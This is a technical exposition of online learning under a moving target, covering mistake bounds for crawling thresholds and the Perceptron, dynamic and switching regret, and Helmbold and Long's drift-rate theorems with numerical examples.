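Chase and Mehalel's bound of order L log T for a fixed target extends to a target that switches at most k times if the learner restarts after each contradiction. Contradictions depend only on the labels, so if the adversary fixes its sequence in advance, the learner's random choices do not affect when the batches end. There are at most k + 1 batches, with lengths that add up to T. Because the logarithm is concave, the total bound is largest when the batches are equally long, so the expected number of mistakes is at most of order (k + 1)L log(T/(k + 1)). For the classes on which Chase and Mehalel prove that the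 logarithm is unavoidable, the adversary can force this order of mistakes by repeating their construction on k + 1 equal stretches, as long as these are long enough. A proper learner therefore incurs the logarithmic factor again after each switch, while the restart bound for an improper learner does not depend on T.

Thresholds avoid this problem. On the 1,023 points, the Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts yes from some point upwards. That rule is itself a threshold, so the restarting learner is already proper and deterministic. Fixed share is also proper if its experts are the rules of the class, because it copies one of them in every round, but its bound grows with ln N and is useless for an infinite class.

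## Gradual movement when an adversary picks the examples

If the target moves in every round, the restart bound for k switches exceeds the number of rounds, so it is useless. When an adversary picks the examples, small moves are no easier to follow than large ones unless the examples keep some distance from the boundary between yes and no.

### A threshold that crawls

Let the target be a threshold at position a between 0 and 1 that may move by at most Δ per round, where Δ is at most 1/2.

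If the threshold a is below 1/2, the adversary shows x = a, whose label is 1 if the threshold stays and 0 if it moves up by Δ. If a is 1/2 or more, the adversary shows x = a − Δ/2, whose label is 0 if the threshold stays and 1 if it moves down by Δ. The adversary can therefore make either label correct while keeping the threshold in the interval and within the allowed drift.

The adversary can work out a deterministic learner's prediction in advance and choose the move that makes it wrong, so the learner errs in every round. Against a randomized learner, the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stay or move, and the learner errs in half of the rounds on average. Making Δ smaller doesn't reduce the number of errors, even if it shrinks from a tenth to a millionth.

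On the continuous line, an adversary can defeat every learner by binary search without moving the target, but on the 1,023 points this method stops after 10 mistakes. A crawling threshold can cause mistakes without limit. If the yes labels start at point 300, the adversary shows that point and either keeps the target or moves the start to 301, whichever makes the learner's prediction wrong. The learner can be wrong in every round, although consecutive targets never disagree on more than one point.

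The adversary needs examples right next to the threshold, and Crammer and colleagues mention requiring a minimum distance from the boundary as one way to limit it. Drawing the examples at random also works without a minimum distance, and the error for a threshold is then of order √(dΔ). For the rotating half-circle, *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes*, by Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, found that the learner need not be given the exact target after each mistake. When the target moves slowly, a learner that rotates its line just far enough to correct each mistake errs about 1.6 times as often as one given the exact target.

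### A Perceptron that follows a moving target

For linear classifiers, the minimum distance from the examples to the boundary is called a margin. Suppose that the labels y_t are +1 or −1, every example x_t has length at most R, the target's weight vector u_t has length at most U, and y_t u_t·x_t ≥ 1 in every round. The distance from x_t to the target's boundary is |u_t·x_t| divided by the length of u_t, so it is at least 1/U. With U = 10, for instance, every example lies at least 0.1 from the boundary. Conversely, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states that the shortest weight vector with no hinge loss has a length inversely proportional to the smallest distance between the examples and the boundary.

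Because of the margin, the weight vector u has to move by at least 2/R to change the label of an example x. For the label to go from yes to no, u·x has to fall from at least 1 to at most −1, and x has length at most R.

The Perceptron (1958) starts with the weight vector w = 0 and predicts the sign of w·x. It changes w only after a mistake. The version used here adds y_t x_t/R² to w and, if the result is longer than U, scales it down to length U. The proof tracks the squared distance between w and the current target u.

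1. *A mistake brings w closer.* The update changes the squared distance by (2/R²)(y w·x − y u·x) + ‖x‖²/R⁴. Because the prediction was wrong, y w·x is at most 0. By the margin, y u·x is at least 1. The last term is at most 1/R², so the squared distance falls by at least 2/R² − 1/R² = 1/R².
2. *The projection does no harm.* The ball is convex and contains u, so replacing w by the nearest point of the ball cannot take it further from u.
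3. *A move of the target costs a limited amount.* Let b be the distance from w to the old target and c the distance to the new one. Both are at most 2U, and they differ by at most the distance that the target moved. Since c² − b² = (c − b)(c + b), the squared distance rises by at most 4U times the length of the move.

The squared distance starts at no more than U² and can never be negative. The total fall is therefore at most U² plus the total rise, which is at most 4U times the path length P. Each mistake accounts for a fall of at least 1/R², so

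mistakes ≤ R²U² + 4R²U·P.

With R = 1 and U = 10, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes on a fixed target, and each unit of path length adds at most 40 more. If all labels flip halfway through, so that the target jumps from u to −u, the path length is at most 20 and the learner makes at most 900 mistakes. These bounds do not depend on the number of rounds.

An exact calculation of the change in squared distance halves the second term. A move from u to u′ changes the squared distance by ‖u′‖² − ‖u‖² − 2w·(u′ − u). The first two parts cancel from one move to the next, and the last is at most 2U times the length of the move, so each unit of path length adds at most 20 mistakes.

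This bound cannot be lowered by much. With R = 1, U = 10 and a space with 100 axes, the adversary can show the unit vector along each axis once and declare every prediction wrong. A weight vector with entries +1 and −1 fits all 100 labels with the required margin, and its length is 10. The adversary then repeats this for a second pass. The weight vector that fits the new labels is at most 20 away from the old one, so 20 units of path length are enough for 100 more mistakes, or 5 per unit. The target doesn't have to jump between passes, because the adversary can add one extra axis on which the label never changes and show easy examples along it for as many rounds as it likes while the target moves slowly.

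### When the bound says nothing

A bound on mistakes is vacuous once it reaches the number of rounds T, which happens here when P reaches (T − R²U²)/(4R²U). In the example with 10,000 rounds, the limit is a path length of 247.5, or about 0.025 per round. The per-round limit hardly changes with more rounds. If the target moves a distance v in every round, the bound allows mistakes in a fraction 4R²U·v of the rounds, plus a term R²U²/T that shrinks as T grows. When v is at least 1/(4R²U), the bound is vacuous for every T.

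The bound also fails when examples come too close to the boundary. If the target has hinge loss on some examples, the decrease in step 1 is smaller, and the bound grows by twice the total hinge loss. For the crawling threshold with weights 1 and −a, the hinge loss is at least 1 − Δ in every round, which adds almost 2T to the bound.

For thresholds, the bound can exceed the number of rounds even with a large margin. Suppose every example is at least ρ = 0.05 from the threshold. With the features x and 1, a threshold at a needs weights 20 and −20a to give the closest examples scores of ±1. Then R² is 2 and U is about 28. Moving the threshold slowly from 0.1 to 0.9 over 1,000 rounds adds 16 to the path length, and the bound is about 5,200 mistakes.

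A learner made for thresholds does much better. Crammer and colleagues describe one that keeps an interval containing every possible target position. It predicts the label that most of those positions imply, cuts the interval when a label rules out part of it, and then widens it by Δ at each end in case the target moves. They analysed it for random examples, but it also works against an adversary if there is a margin ρ and the learner knows ρ and Δ.

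Let ℓ be the length of the interval. A mistake on x rules out at least half of it, and the margin rules out a further ρ, so at most ℓ/2 − ρ remains. The quantity ℓ + 2ρ has therefore at least halved. Widening multiplies it by at most 1 + Δ/ρ. It starts at 1 + 2ρ and cannot fall below 2ρ, so

mistakes ≤ log₂(1 + 1/(2ρ)) + T log₂(1 + Δ/ρ).

For the slow creep, this bound is 26 mistakes. The order of magnitude is right, because an adversary can always force some mistakes by moving the threshold back and forth over one point. Changing the point's label requires moving the threshold from 0.05 on one side to 0.05 on the other, so a threshold that travels 0.8 in total can change the label eight times.

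Crammer and colleagues designed the learner for their own model, where the adversary picks a distribution for each round but must not give probability above λ to any interval as wide as one step of the target. If the target never moves more than one step per round, the learner's long-run error is at most √(5λ), or about 7% for λ = 0.001. They prove that no learner can do better than order √λ. In the proof, the adversary tosses a coin every 2/√λ rounds and either leaves the threshold alone or moves it away and back. It puts probability √λ on the stretch that the threshold might be crossing, so the learner rarely gets an example that would show whether the threshold is moving.

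### Published versions of the Perceptron bound

The projection requires the learner to know U. Cavallanti and colleagues avoid this with a Perceptron that puts no cap on the length of its weight vector but shrinks the vector slightly before each update. After k mistakes, it multiplies the old vector by 1 − λ/(λ + k), where λ now controls how fast the learner forgets. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary Perceptron, for which their bound grows with the square of the path length P. With λ = P/(4U), the bound becomes linear in P.

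They also analyse a Perceptron that stores at most B of the examples on which it erred. When the store is full, it discards one at random to make room for the next. With U = 10 and B = 900, their theorem bounds the expected number of mistakes. The table compares the guarantees for R = 1 and U = 10, when every example respects the margin.

| Learner | P = 0 | P = 8 | P = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
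| Projected Perceptron | 100 | 420 | 4,100 |
| Ordinary Perceptron | 766 | 2,443 | 89,707 |
| Shrinking Perceptron, tuned to P | 820 | 5,593 | 60,477 |
| Perceptron storing 900 examples | about 20,000 | about 20,500 | about 26,000 |

The published constants are large, partly because the proofs have to control a weight vector that isn't confined to a ball. The tuned Perceptron, which deliberately forgets, has a lower mistake bound than the ordinary one only when the target's path length exceeds about 60.

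Experimental results are consistent with this. Cavallanti and colleagues used 20,000 news stories and changed the target topic up to seven times. When the changes were frequent, the shrinking Perceptron, with its setting tuned by hand, made fewer errors than the ordinary one. Limiting the memory helped most when the learner could store about as many examples as the number of mistakes it needed to learn one topic, because a larger store left it more to unlearn after a change. Crammer and colleagues tested slow movement, using 5,000 artificial examples and a target that took a small random step after each one. The best settings they found for the shrinking and limited-memory versions made both identical to the ordinary Perceptron.

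### Dynamic regret

Most recent work on moving targets doesn't count mistakes. It belongs to online convex optimization, where the learner chooses a point w_t from a convex set and then sees a convex loss function f_t. For a linear classifier, w_t is the weight vector and f_t can be the hinge loss on the current example. The dynamic regret against a sequence of comparators u_1, …, u_T is

Σ f_t(w_t) − Σ f_t(u_t),

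which is the learner's total loss minus that of the comparators. If the comparator never changes, this is the ordinary static regret. If it changes only a few times, it is called switching regret.

The standard method is online gradient descent, which moves w_t a step of size η against the slope of f_t and projects back onto the set. The proof follows the squared distance again. Sakaue, Bao and Cao (2025), in *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses*, state the result as

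regret ≤ (D/η)(D/2 + P) + ηG²T/2

when the set has diameter D, no slope exceeds G, and η is constant. The first term is the cost of the starting distance and the movement, and the second comes from overshooting in each step. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the regret is of order √T·(1 + P), which is the form that Zinkevich proved in 2003. If η is chosen to fit P, the bound becomes G√(D(D + 2P)T), of order √(T(1 + P)).

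No method has worst-case regret of lower order than √(T(1 + P)). *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* describes an algorithm called Ader that attains this order without being given P. Ader runs gradient descent with several step sizes at once and weights the copies by their past losses. According to *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026), the best achievable regret per round tends to zero exactly when P grows more slowly than D times T.

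Path length can overstate the difficulty of a target whose movement is predictable. *Dynamical Models and Tracking Regret in Online Convex Programming* (Hall and Willett, 2013) applies a model of the movement after each gradient step, and its bound counts only the comparator's departures from that model. If a threshold rises by 0.0008 in every round and the model includes this, the movement adds nothing to the bound. The model must not move points further apart, because that would magnify earlier errors.

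### Why low regret can go with many mistakes

Regret is the learner's loss minus the comparator's, so it can also be small when both losses are large. The crawling threshold is an extreme case. A learner that keeps w = 0 forever has a hinge loss of 1 in every round, and the true targets have a loss of at least 1 − Δ. The dynamic regret is therefore at most Δ per round, even though the adversary can make the learner's prediction wrong in every round and the targets never err.

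A wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the number of mistakes is at most the regret plus the comparators' total hinge loss. That total can be of order T if there is no margin. Even with a margin, which makes it zero, the resulting mistake bound is weaker than the Perceptron bound. For R = 1, U = 10, P = 8 and T = 10,000, the set has diameter 20 and the tuned regret bound is about 2,680. The Perceptron bound is 420 and, unlike the regret bound, does not grow with T.

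Sakaue and colleagues show how to remove the dependence on T in general. They choose the label at random, in such a way that the probability of a mistake is at most 1 − α times the loss L of the current weight vector. For two labels, and a smooth hinge or logistic loss, α is 1/2. They also use losses whose squared slope is at most 2βL for some constant β, so that the slope is small whenever the loss is small. With η = α/β, overshooting then costs at most αL per round, which is exactly the gap between the loss and the probability of a mistake. The two cancel, leaving

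expected mistakes ≤ F + (βD/α)(D/2 + P),

where F is the total loss of the comparators. For two labels and a ball of radius U, the second term is 4βU² + 4βU·P, which has the same form as the Perceptron bound. The same bound holds on any stretch of consecutive rounds, with F and P measured on that stretch. They also prove a lower bound showing that the dependence on F and P is tight. Neither result contradicts the crawling threshold, because F then grows with T.

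### Turning gradual movement into switches

A slowly moving target stays close to where it was for a while, so one could approximate it by a target that switches occasionally and use the methods for switches. With a margin, this works directly. As long as u_t is within 1/(2R) of an earlier position, that position still classifies every example correctly with half the margin, so the approximating target needs to switch at most 2R·P times. For R = 1 and U = 10, a Perceptron that restarts whenever no single vector fits the recent labels with half the margin makes at most 400 + 802P mistakes, compared with at most 100 + 40P for one that never restarts. Restarts add mistakes because each one discards a weight vector that was nearly right.

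Dynamic regret bounds weaken in the same way. Suppose the stand-in stays fixed until the comparator is more than ε away and then jumps to it. It switches at most P/ε times, but its loss can differ from the comparator's by Gε in every round. Choosing ε to balance the regret from switching against this difference gives a regret of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3), which is worse than √(T(1 + P)) unless P is as large as T.

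*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the loss with a random stand-in. When the comparator moves a distance δ smaller than ε, the stand-in jumps with probability δ/ε to the point at distance ε from the comparator's old position, in the direction of the move. Otherwise it stays where it is. In the slow creep with ε = 0.1, it jumps with probability 0.008 in each round, or about eight times in 1,000 rounds, as often as the ordinary stand-in. The ordinary one always lags behind the threshold, but the random one jumps ahead and the threshold then catches up and passes it, so its average position is exactly at the threshold.

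If the losses are linear, a stand-in that is right on average has the right loss on average, so the approximation adds no error. Replacing general convex losses with linear ones does not lower the regret, so the same argument covers them. Wang and colleagues can then make ε as large as the radius of the set, which makes the number of switches proportional to P, and the known bound for switching regret gives √(T(1 + P)). For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, the error is of order ε² per round, and they obtain T^(1/3)P^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. The learner runs an existing method for switching regret. Only the proof uses the random stand-in, which the paper says GPT-6 Astra helped to find.

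### When changing the decision is expensive

In some applications, adapting also has a cost, such as that of replacing a deployed model or starting a server, which may be the same however small the change is. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* adds a fixed penalty for every round in which the learner's decision differs from the previous one. The standard method for a fixed comparator minimizes the sum of all past losses plus random noise, and keeps its old decision as often as possible.

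After a single switch of the comparator, this method's regret can be proportional to T, because the many old losses outweigh the new ones. Restarting it every m rounds helps only partly. If m is large, a switch in the middle of a block can add up to about m to the regret. If m is small, relearning from scratch adds about √m per block, or T/√m in total. For τ switches, the best fixed m leaves a regret of about T^(2/3)τ^(1/3), up to a logarithm, and the paper proves that this kind of learner can't avoid it. For a million rounds with 10 switches, that is about 21,500 without constants and logarithms, while √((τ + 1)T) is about 3,300.

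The paper's remedy is to run copies of the algorithm that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. A second algorithm weights the copies, counting each one's changes as part of its loss, and draws each decision so that it differs from the previous one as rarely as possible. This method doesn't need to know τ, and its regret, including the penalties, is of order √((τ + 1)T) up to logarithmic factors.

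For a comparator that moves a little in every round, the same algorithm guarantees only about T^(2/3)P^(1/3). The learner incurs the full penalty for every change, however small, while the path length counts only the distance the comparator moves. When the learner's penalty is also proportional to the distance moved, *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* shows that a learner can still attain √(T(1 + P)) without knowing P. Whether a learner can reach that rate with a fixed penalty per change is an open question.

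## Gradual movement when the examples are random

If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution P, a learner does far better than against the crawling threshold, because a slight move of the target rarely affects the label of the next example. Suppose that the adversary chooses the whole sequence of targets before the first draw, that the learner sees every label and all labels are correct, and that the learner knows the drift rate Δ.

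### How long the window should be

The learner keeps a window of the m most recent labelled examples. In each round it does three things.

1. It finds the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest labels in the window.
2. It predicts the label that this rule gives to the new example.
3. It adds the new example and its correct label to the window and drops the oldest example.

The fitted rule can be wrong for two reasons. First, m examples determine even a fixed target only approximately, with an estimation error of about d/m for a class of VC dimension d. Second, some labels may be out of date. The target from i rounds ago can disagree with the current one with probability up to iΔ, so the oldest label in the window is out of date with probability up to mΔ, and the average label with up to about half that probability. A longer window reduces the estimation error but makes outdated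 labels more likely.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total error is d/m + mΔ. It is smallest when m = √(d/Δ), where both terms equal √(dΔ). By this estimate, with d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window has about 1,000 examples and the error is about 1%, or about 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds. On average, at most about five of the 1,000 labels are out of date, but the learner cannot tell which.

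The window length only needs to be roughly right. At half or twice the best length, the sum of the two terms is 25% larger, but at ten times the best length it is about five times as large.

When the threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.9 in 1,000 equal steps and the examples are uniform, d = 1 and Δ = 0.0008, so the best window has only about 35 examples and the error is about 2.8%. A learner that kept all 1,000 labels would end up with a threshold near 0.5, the middle of the target's past positions, because that threshold disagrees with the fewest labels. The target would be at 0.9 by then, so the learner would be wrong on 40% of new examples.

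### Helmbold and Long's theorem

Helmbold and Long ask the question the other way round. They fix the error ε that the learner may have and look for the fastest drift at which it can still achieve it. A learner tracks a class with error ε at drift rate Δ if, after some initial number of rounds, its probability of a mistake is at most ε in every round. This must hold for every distribution P and every sequence of targets with drift rate at most Δ. Their theorem is that a learner that minimizes disagreements on a window of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples achieves this whenever

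Δ ≤ c·ε²/(d log(1/ε)),

where c is a constant. Solving for ε gives an error of order √(dΔ log(1/Δ)). To halve the error, the target has to move slightly more than four times as slowly.

Helmbold and Long show only that no bad rule fits nearly all the labels in the window. They take m large enough for the result on random samples in step 3, and Δ small enough that the current target disagrees with at most mε/24 of those labels on average. This gives a better bound than the obvious proof, which would show that the window gives an accurate estimate of every rule's error. Such estimates are only accurate to about √(d/m), which is much larger than d/m. Balancing √(d/m) against mΔ gives an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), or 4.6% in the example with d = 10.

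1. *The current target fits most of the window.* The examples are independent, so the number of labels that the current target contradicts is rarely far above its average. It exceeds mε/12 with probability at most ε/6.
2. *The chosen rule is close to the current target on the window.* It disagrees with no more labels than the target does, so with at most mε/12. Wherever the rule and the target differ, one of them contradicts the label, so they differ on at most mε/6 of the examples.
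3. *The chosen rule is also close to the target on new examples.* Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth had shown in 1989 that a random sample of this size exposes bad rules. With probability at least 1 − ε/3, every rule that differs from the target with probability ε/3 or more differs from it on at least a fraction ε/6 of the window. The chosen rule therefore errs with probability at most about ε/3.

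The three probabilities add up to 5ε/6, which leaves ε/6 for the chance that a randomized method fails to find a good rule. The learner can also use a rule whose number of disagreements is within a constant factor of the minimum, since this changes only the constant c.

The constants in Helmbold and Long's proof are large. With d = 10, guaranteeing even a 50% error takes a window of about 23,000 examples and a drift rate below about 0.000002, so the theorem guarantees nothing at Δ = 0.00001. The actual error is probably much closer to √(dΔ). For half-planes through the origin, which have d = 2, Kuh and colleagues derived a mistake rate of about √(πΔ/2) for their line-rotating learner. At Δ = 0.0001 this is about 1.3%, while √(dΔ) is 1.4%. Their simulations, of a million rounds each, match the derived rate closely when the drift is slow.

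### Removing the logarithm

With Δ = 0.00001, the logarithm multiplies the error by about 3.4. It appears because the learner may choose any rule that fits. Even when the target is fixed, an unlucky choice can have an error of order (d/m) log(m/d) instead of d/m. Long (1999) removed the logarithm in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*. Hanneke and colleagues report that Long's learner keeps its error at or below ε for every drift rate up to a constant times ε²/d. The guarantee starts after on the order of d/ε rounds, which is about 1,000 in the example, or one full window.

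Long's learner modifies one-inclusion graph prediction, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed for a fixed target. The learner takes the m examples in the window and the new one, and lists every way the class can label these m + 1 points. It builds a graph with one node for each labelling and an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one point. Only the new point's label is unknown, so at most two labellings fit the known labels, and if two do, an edge joins them.

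To choose between them, the learner gives every edge a direction, without regard to which point is new, and predicts the new point's label from the labelling that the edge between the two points to. In a class of VC dimension d, it can always direct the edges so that at most d of them leave any node. It errs only if the edge it uses leaves the true labelling, which can happen for at most d of the m + 1 points. Because the points are independent draws from P, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a mistake is at most d/(m + 1).

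For thresholds, the labellings of the m + 1 points form a chain, each with one more yes than the one before. If every edge points to the labelling with fewer yeses, the learner answers no everywhere between the highest no and the lowest yes. It errs only if the new example is the lowest yes of all m + 1 points, which happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1).

This argument fails when the target moves. The labels in the window may come from several targets, so there may be no rule in the class that fits them all. The points are also no longer interchangeable, because older labels are less reliable. Long's modification handles both problems and still achieves an error of order √(dΔ).

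### Why no learner can do better

For the lower bound, Helmbold and Long divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces. In each piece, a rule answers yes on an initial segment of any length, from zero to the whole piece, and no on the rest. With n = 1, this is a threshold with yes and no swapped. The class has VC dimension n, because one point in each piece can get either label independently of the others.

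One illustration of the argument is a water truck that drives slowly along a dusty road and is equally likely to be spraying or empty. An observer picks random points on the road and has to predict whether each one is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The observer has to guess at the first point behind the truck, but the result reveals whether the truck is spraying, so the observer can predict every later point correctly.

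The adversary runs one such truck in each of the n pieces. It tosses a coin for each piece, and either leaves the segment empty or makes it grow by Δ/n per round, so the drift rate is at most Δ. After t rounds the trucks have passed a fraction tΔ of the interval, so the next example lands behind one of them with probability tΔ. On average, about t²Δ/(2n) earlier examples have landed behind that same truck. For t = √(n/Δ) this average is 1/2, and the probability that there were none is about 0.6. In that case the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its error is at least about 0.3·√(nΔ). With n = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the trucks have passed 1% of the interval after 1,000 rounds, and no learner can have an error much below 0.3%. The published theorem is slightly weaker. For ε up to 1/e² (about 0.135), it rules out an error of ε at a drift rate of e⁴ε²/n (about 55ε²/n).

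The theorem concerns a single round, but the adversary can keep causing mistakes. After 1,000 rounds it shrinks the segments back at the same speed, then tosses new coins and repeats the 2,000-round cycle. In each cycle, the probability that at least one example lands behind a given piece's truck while its segment could be growing is about 0.39. If this happens, the piece causes half a mistake on average. Ten pieces therefore cause about two mistakes per cycle, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. This is a tenth of the 10,000 from the window calculation, but both depend on d and Δ in the same way.

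The lower bound also holds for halfspaces and rectangles because they contain copies of this class. Helmbold and Long leave out the details, but here is one way to show it for halfspaces. The answer for a halfspace in n dimensions is yes when a weighted sum of the n features exceeds a fixed number, here 1. The adversary places the point at a fraction s of piece i at distance 2 − s along coordinate axis i. The weighted sum is then w_i(2 − s), so the answer is yes exactly when s is below 2 − 1/w_i. Weights between 1/2 and 1 can produce an initial segment of any length, and each weight affects only its own axis. A learner that could track halfspaces with error below the bound could therefore do the same for the n pieces.

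A rectangular box in n dimensions has 2n faces. The adversary puts 2n pieces on the axes, one on each side of the origin along each axis, and the position of each face determines how much of its piece lies inside the box. The VC dimension d is n + 1 for halfspaces and 2n for boxes, so in both cases the lower bound is of order √(dΔ).

Some classes with the same VC dimension are easier to track. The class with two rules, always yes and always no, has d = 1, like thresholds. Its rules disagree on every example, so the target can't move if Δ is below 1, and one label is enough to identify it.

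### When the drift rate varies

The proof with the window doesn't require every step of the target to be small. It only requires that the current target disagree, on average, with few of the labels in the window. Hanneke and colleagues use this to allow a separate limit Δ_t on the change in each round. If the learner knows these limits, its probability of a mistake in round t is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all window lengths m below t, of

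(1/m) Σ_{i=t−m}^{t−1} (Δ_{i+1} + … + Δ_t) + d log(m/d)/m.

The sum in brackets is an upper bound on how often the target of round i disagrees with the current one, and the formula averages this bound over the window. If the per-round drift limits all equal Δ, the result is again √(dΔ log(1/Δ)). If the target changes completely in one round and is otherwise fixed, the learner's window should reach back only to that change.

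The same total drift can therefore lead to very different numbers of mistakes. The table uses d = 10 and a million rounds, and leaves out the constants and the logarithm in the bound.

| How the target moves | Total drift | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 0.00001 in every round | 10 | about 10,000 |
| By 1/t in round t | about 14 | about 6,300 |
| By a complete change every 100,000 rounds | 10 | about 1,000 |

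When the target's drift rate falls as 1/t, the best window in round t has about √(dt) examples, and the error falls to about √(d/t). When the target instead changes completely every 100,000 rounds, the error r rounds after a change is about d/r, so the learner makes about 100 mistakes per change. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) also bounds the total number of mistakes when only the average drift over the rounds is limited.

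### When the mistake rate falls to zero

Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the total drift Δ_1 + … + Δ_T is o(T), meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then the expected number of mistakes can also be o(T).

A fixed window of M examples is enough to see why. In each round, the error is at most a constant times the drift within the last M rounds plus d log(M/d)/M. When these errors are added up over all rounds, each Δ_t appears at most M times. Apart from the first M rounds, the number of mistakes is therefore at most a constant times

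M·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_T) + T·d log(M/d)/M.

Dividing by T gives the mistake rate. For any fixed M, the first term goes to zero as T grows, because the total drift is o(T). The learner can make the remaining term, d log(M/d)/M, arbitrarily small by choosing a larger M.

Suppose one target changes completely in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and another changes completely in every thousandth round. Both change 1,000 times in the first million rounds. The first target's changes become rarer, so their total is o(T) and the mistake rate goes to zero, while the second target keeps changing at the same rate, so its total is not o(T) and the condition fails.

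For many classes the condition is also necessary. Hanneke and colleagues prove this for half-circles, with examples uniform on the circle. In round t, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to rotate the half-circle clockwise or anticlockwise by an angle of πΔ_t. If Δ_t is at most 1/2, the two possible new targets disagree on a fraction 2Δ_t of the circle. Even a learner that knows the previous target exactly can only guess the labels in that region, so it errs with probability at least Δ_t. Over T rounds it makes at least Δ_1 + … + Δ_T mistakes on average, and if that total is not o(T), neither is the number of mistakes. Since this bound holds on average over the coin tosses, it also holds for at least one sequence of targets fixed in advance. The same argument works for linear classifiers in higher dimensions and for rectangles.

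### If the adversary reacts to the examples

Step 1 of Helmbold and Long's proof assumes that the adversary fixes the targets before the first example is drawn. An adversary that sees each example before choosing the next target can move the target to contradict as many of the labels in the window as possible.

An adversary that adapts its targets to earlier examples gains little. Let h_s be the target at the start of the window. The adversary chooses the target of round i before seeing that round's example, so the target and h_s disagree on the example with probability at most mΔ, regardless of what happened earlier. Few labels in the window therefore contradict h_s. The current target may depend on all the examples, but it is still a rule in the class that disagrees with h_s with probability at most mΔ. With high probability, no such rule differs from h_s on more than about m²Δ + d log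 m of the examples in the window, leaving out constants. The current target therefore contradicts at most about that many labels. With the best window, m²Δ equals d, so the error is still of order √(dΔ) up to a logarithm.

A target that moves in a random direction each round is easier to follow than one that always moves away from the learner's hypothesis. Kuh and colleagues compared these two kinds of adversary for a rotating half-plane. If the target always moves away by Δ per round, it is iΔ from the hypothesis after i rounds. The expected number of mistakes by then is about i²Δ/2, which reaches one after roughly √(2/Δ) rounds. With random directions, most steps cancel out, and the target is only about √i·Δ away. It then takes about Δ^(−2/3) rounds to cause one mistake, so the mistake rate is of order Δ^(2/3) instead of √Δ.

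In simulations with random directions, a learner that is told the exact target after each mistake has an error rate of about 0.6·Δ^(2/3). At Δ = 0.0001, this is 0.13%, compared with 0.8% against the adversary that always moves away.

### If the examples depend on one another

Examples can depend on one another even when no adversary picks them. Helmbold and Long mention 1990 work by Aldous and Vazirani in which the target is fixed and the examples come from a Markov chain, so each example is random but depends on the one before.

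In the simplest case, each draw from P appears ten times in a row. A window of m rounds then contains only m/10 different examples, so the estimation error is about 10d/m. The best window is √10 times as long as before, and in the example with d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the error on a fresh draw rises from about 1% to about 3.2%. But the mistake rate falls to about 0.3%, because in nine rounds out of ten the learner sees an example whose label it learned in the previous round, and that label has changed with probability at most Δ. The error on a fresh draw is therefore ten times the mistake rate, although the two are equal when the examples are independent.

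### If the distribution moves too

The distribution of the examples can drift as well. Suppose the joint distribution of example and label changes by at most Δ in total variation from one round to the next. An example from i rounds ago then comes from a distribution within iΔ of the current one. We can therefore treat the window as m draws from the current distribution, of which an adversary has replaced at most about m²Δ/2 on average. In the numerical example, this is about five of 1,000 draws, as with a moving target, and the rest of the argument is much the same. Ma and colleagues give √(dΔ) as the optimal order for this kind of drift when the labels are correct.

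Drift in the distribution can be as harmful as drift in the target. According to *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, if the target is fixed and the distribution changes by at most order ε²/(d log(1/ε)) per round, any learner that fits all the labels achieves error ε. This is the same tolerable rate as in Helmbold and Long's theorem, even though old labels never become false. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* covers drift in both at once. Its general-purpose algorithm has an error within a logarithmic factor of the best a learner could achieve if only one of the two drifted.

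Crammer and colleagues go further and let the adversary pick a new distribution every round, as long as the probability that two near rules disagree never exceeds λ. A window of old examples is then unreliable, because those examples may come from a region that no longer matters. For a class of N rules, Crammer and colleagues instead run an algorithm for prediction with expert advice, with the rules as experts, and restart it every √(ln N/λ) rounds.

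Within such a batch, the first target remains a good expert. It disagrees with the target i rounds later with probability at most iλ, so it makes at most about (ln N)/2 mistakes on average over the whole batch. Some expert algorithms do especially well when the best expert makes few mistakes, and they make on the order of ln N mistakes per batch here. Dividing by the batch length gives an error rate of order √(λ ln N). For the 1,024 thresholds and λ = 0.001, a batch lasts about 83 rounds, and the error rate is about 8% without constants. The bound also allows up to λT larger shifts, because each one affects at most one batch.

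For infinite classes with a finite VC dimension, Crammer and colleagues say that the result holds only for certain definitions of near.

### Drift with a known structure

The rate √(dΔ) is the best possible against a target that may move in any direction at any time, but a learner can do better if it knows more about the movement. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni studied several such restrictions. In one of their models, as Crammer and colleagues describe it, the target may change arbitrarily but only infrequently. The last row of the table above is an example, with about a tenth as many mistakes as under steady drift with the same total movement. In another, the target takes a slow walk on a graph whose nodes are the rules, so it can only move to a neighbour of the current rule. On the 1,023 points, for example, the neighbours of a threshold could be the two thresholds that start one point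 higher or lower. When each rule has fewer neighbours, the learner has fewer possible histories of the target to tell apart.

Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni also distinguish prediction from estimation. In estimation, the learner sees a whole batch of labels before reconstructing the target for each round. This is easier than prediction because the labels from after a change help to locate it. Their paper gives a general way to turn a successful estimation method into a prediction method.

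Another kind of structure is movement at a constant speed. Crammer and colleagues credit Freund and Mansour with showing that improvements are possible if the joint distribution changes at a constant rate. For a threshold that rises from 0 to 1 by 0.00001 per round, the window method has an error of about 0.3% and makes about 300 mistakes in 100,000 rounds. A learner that knows the speed is constant can look for a starting position and a speed that fit all the labels so far. These two numbers never change, so no label goes out of date. Ignoring constant factors, the error after t rounds is about 2/t, which adds up to about 23 mistakes over the 100,000 rounds.

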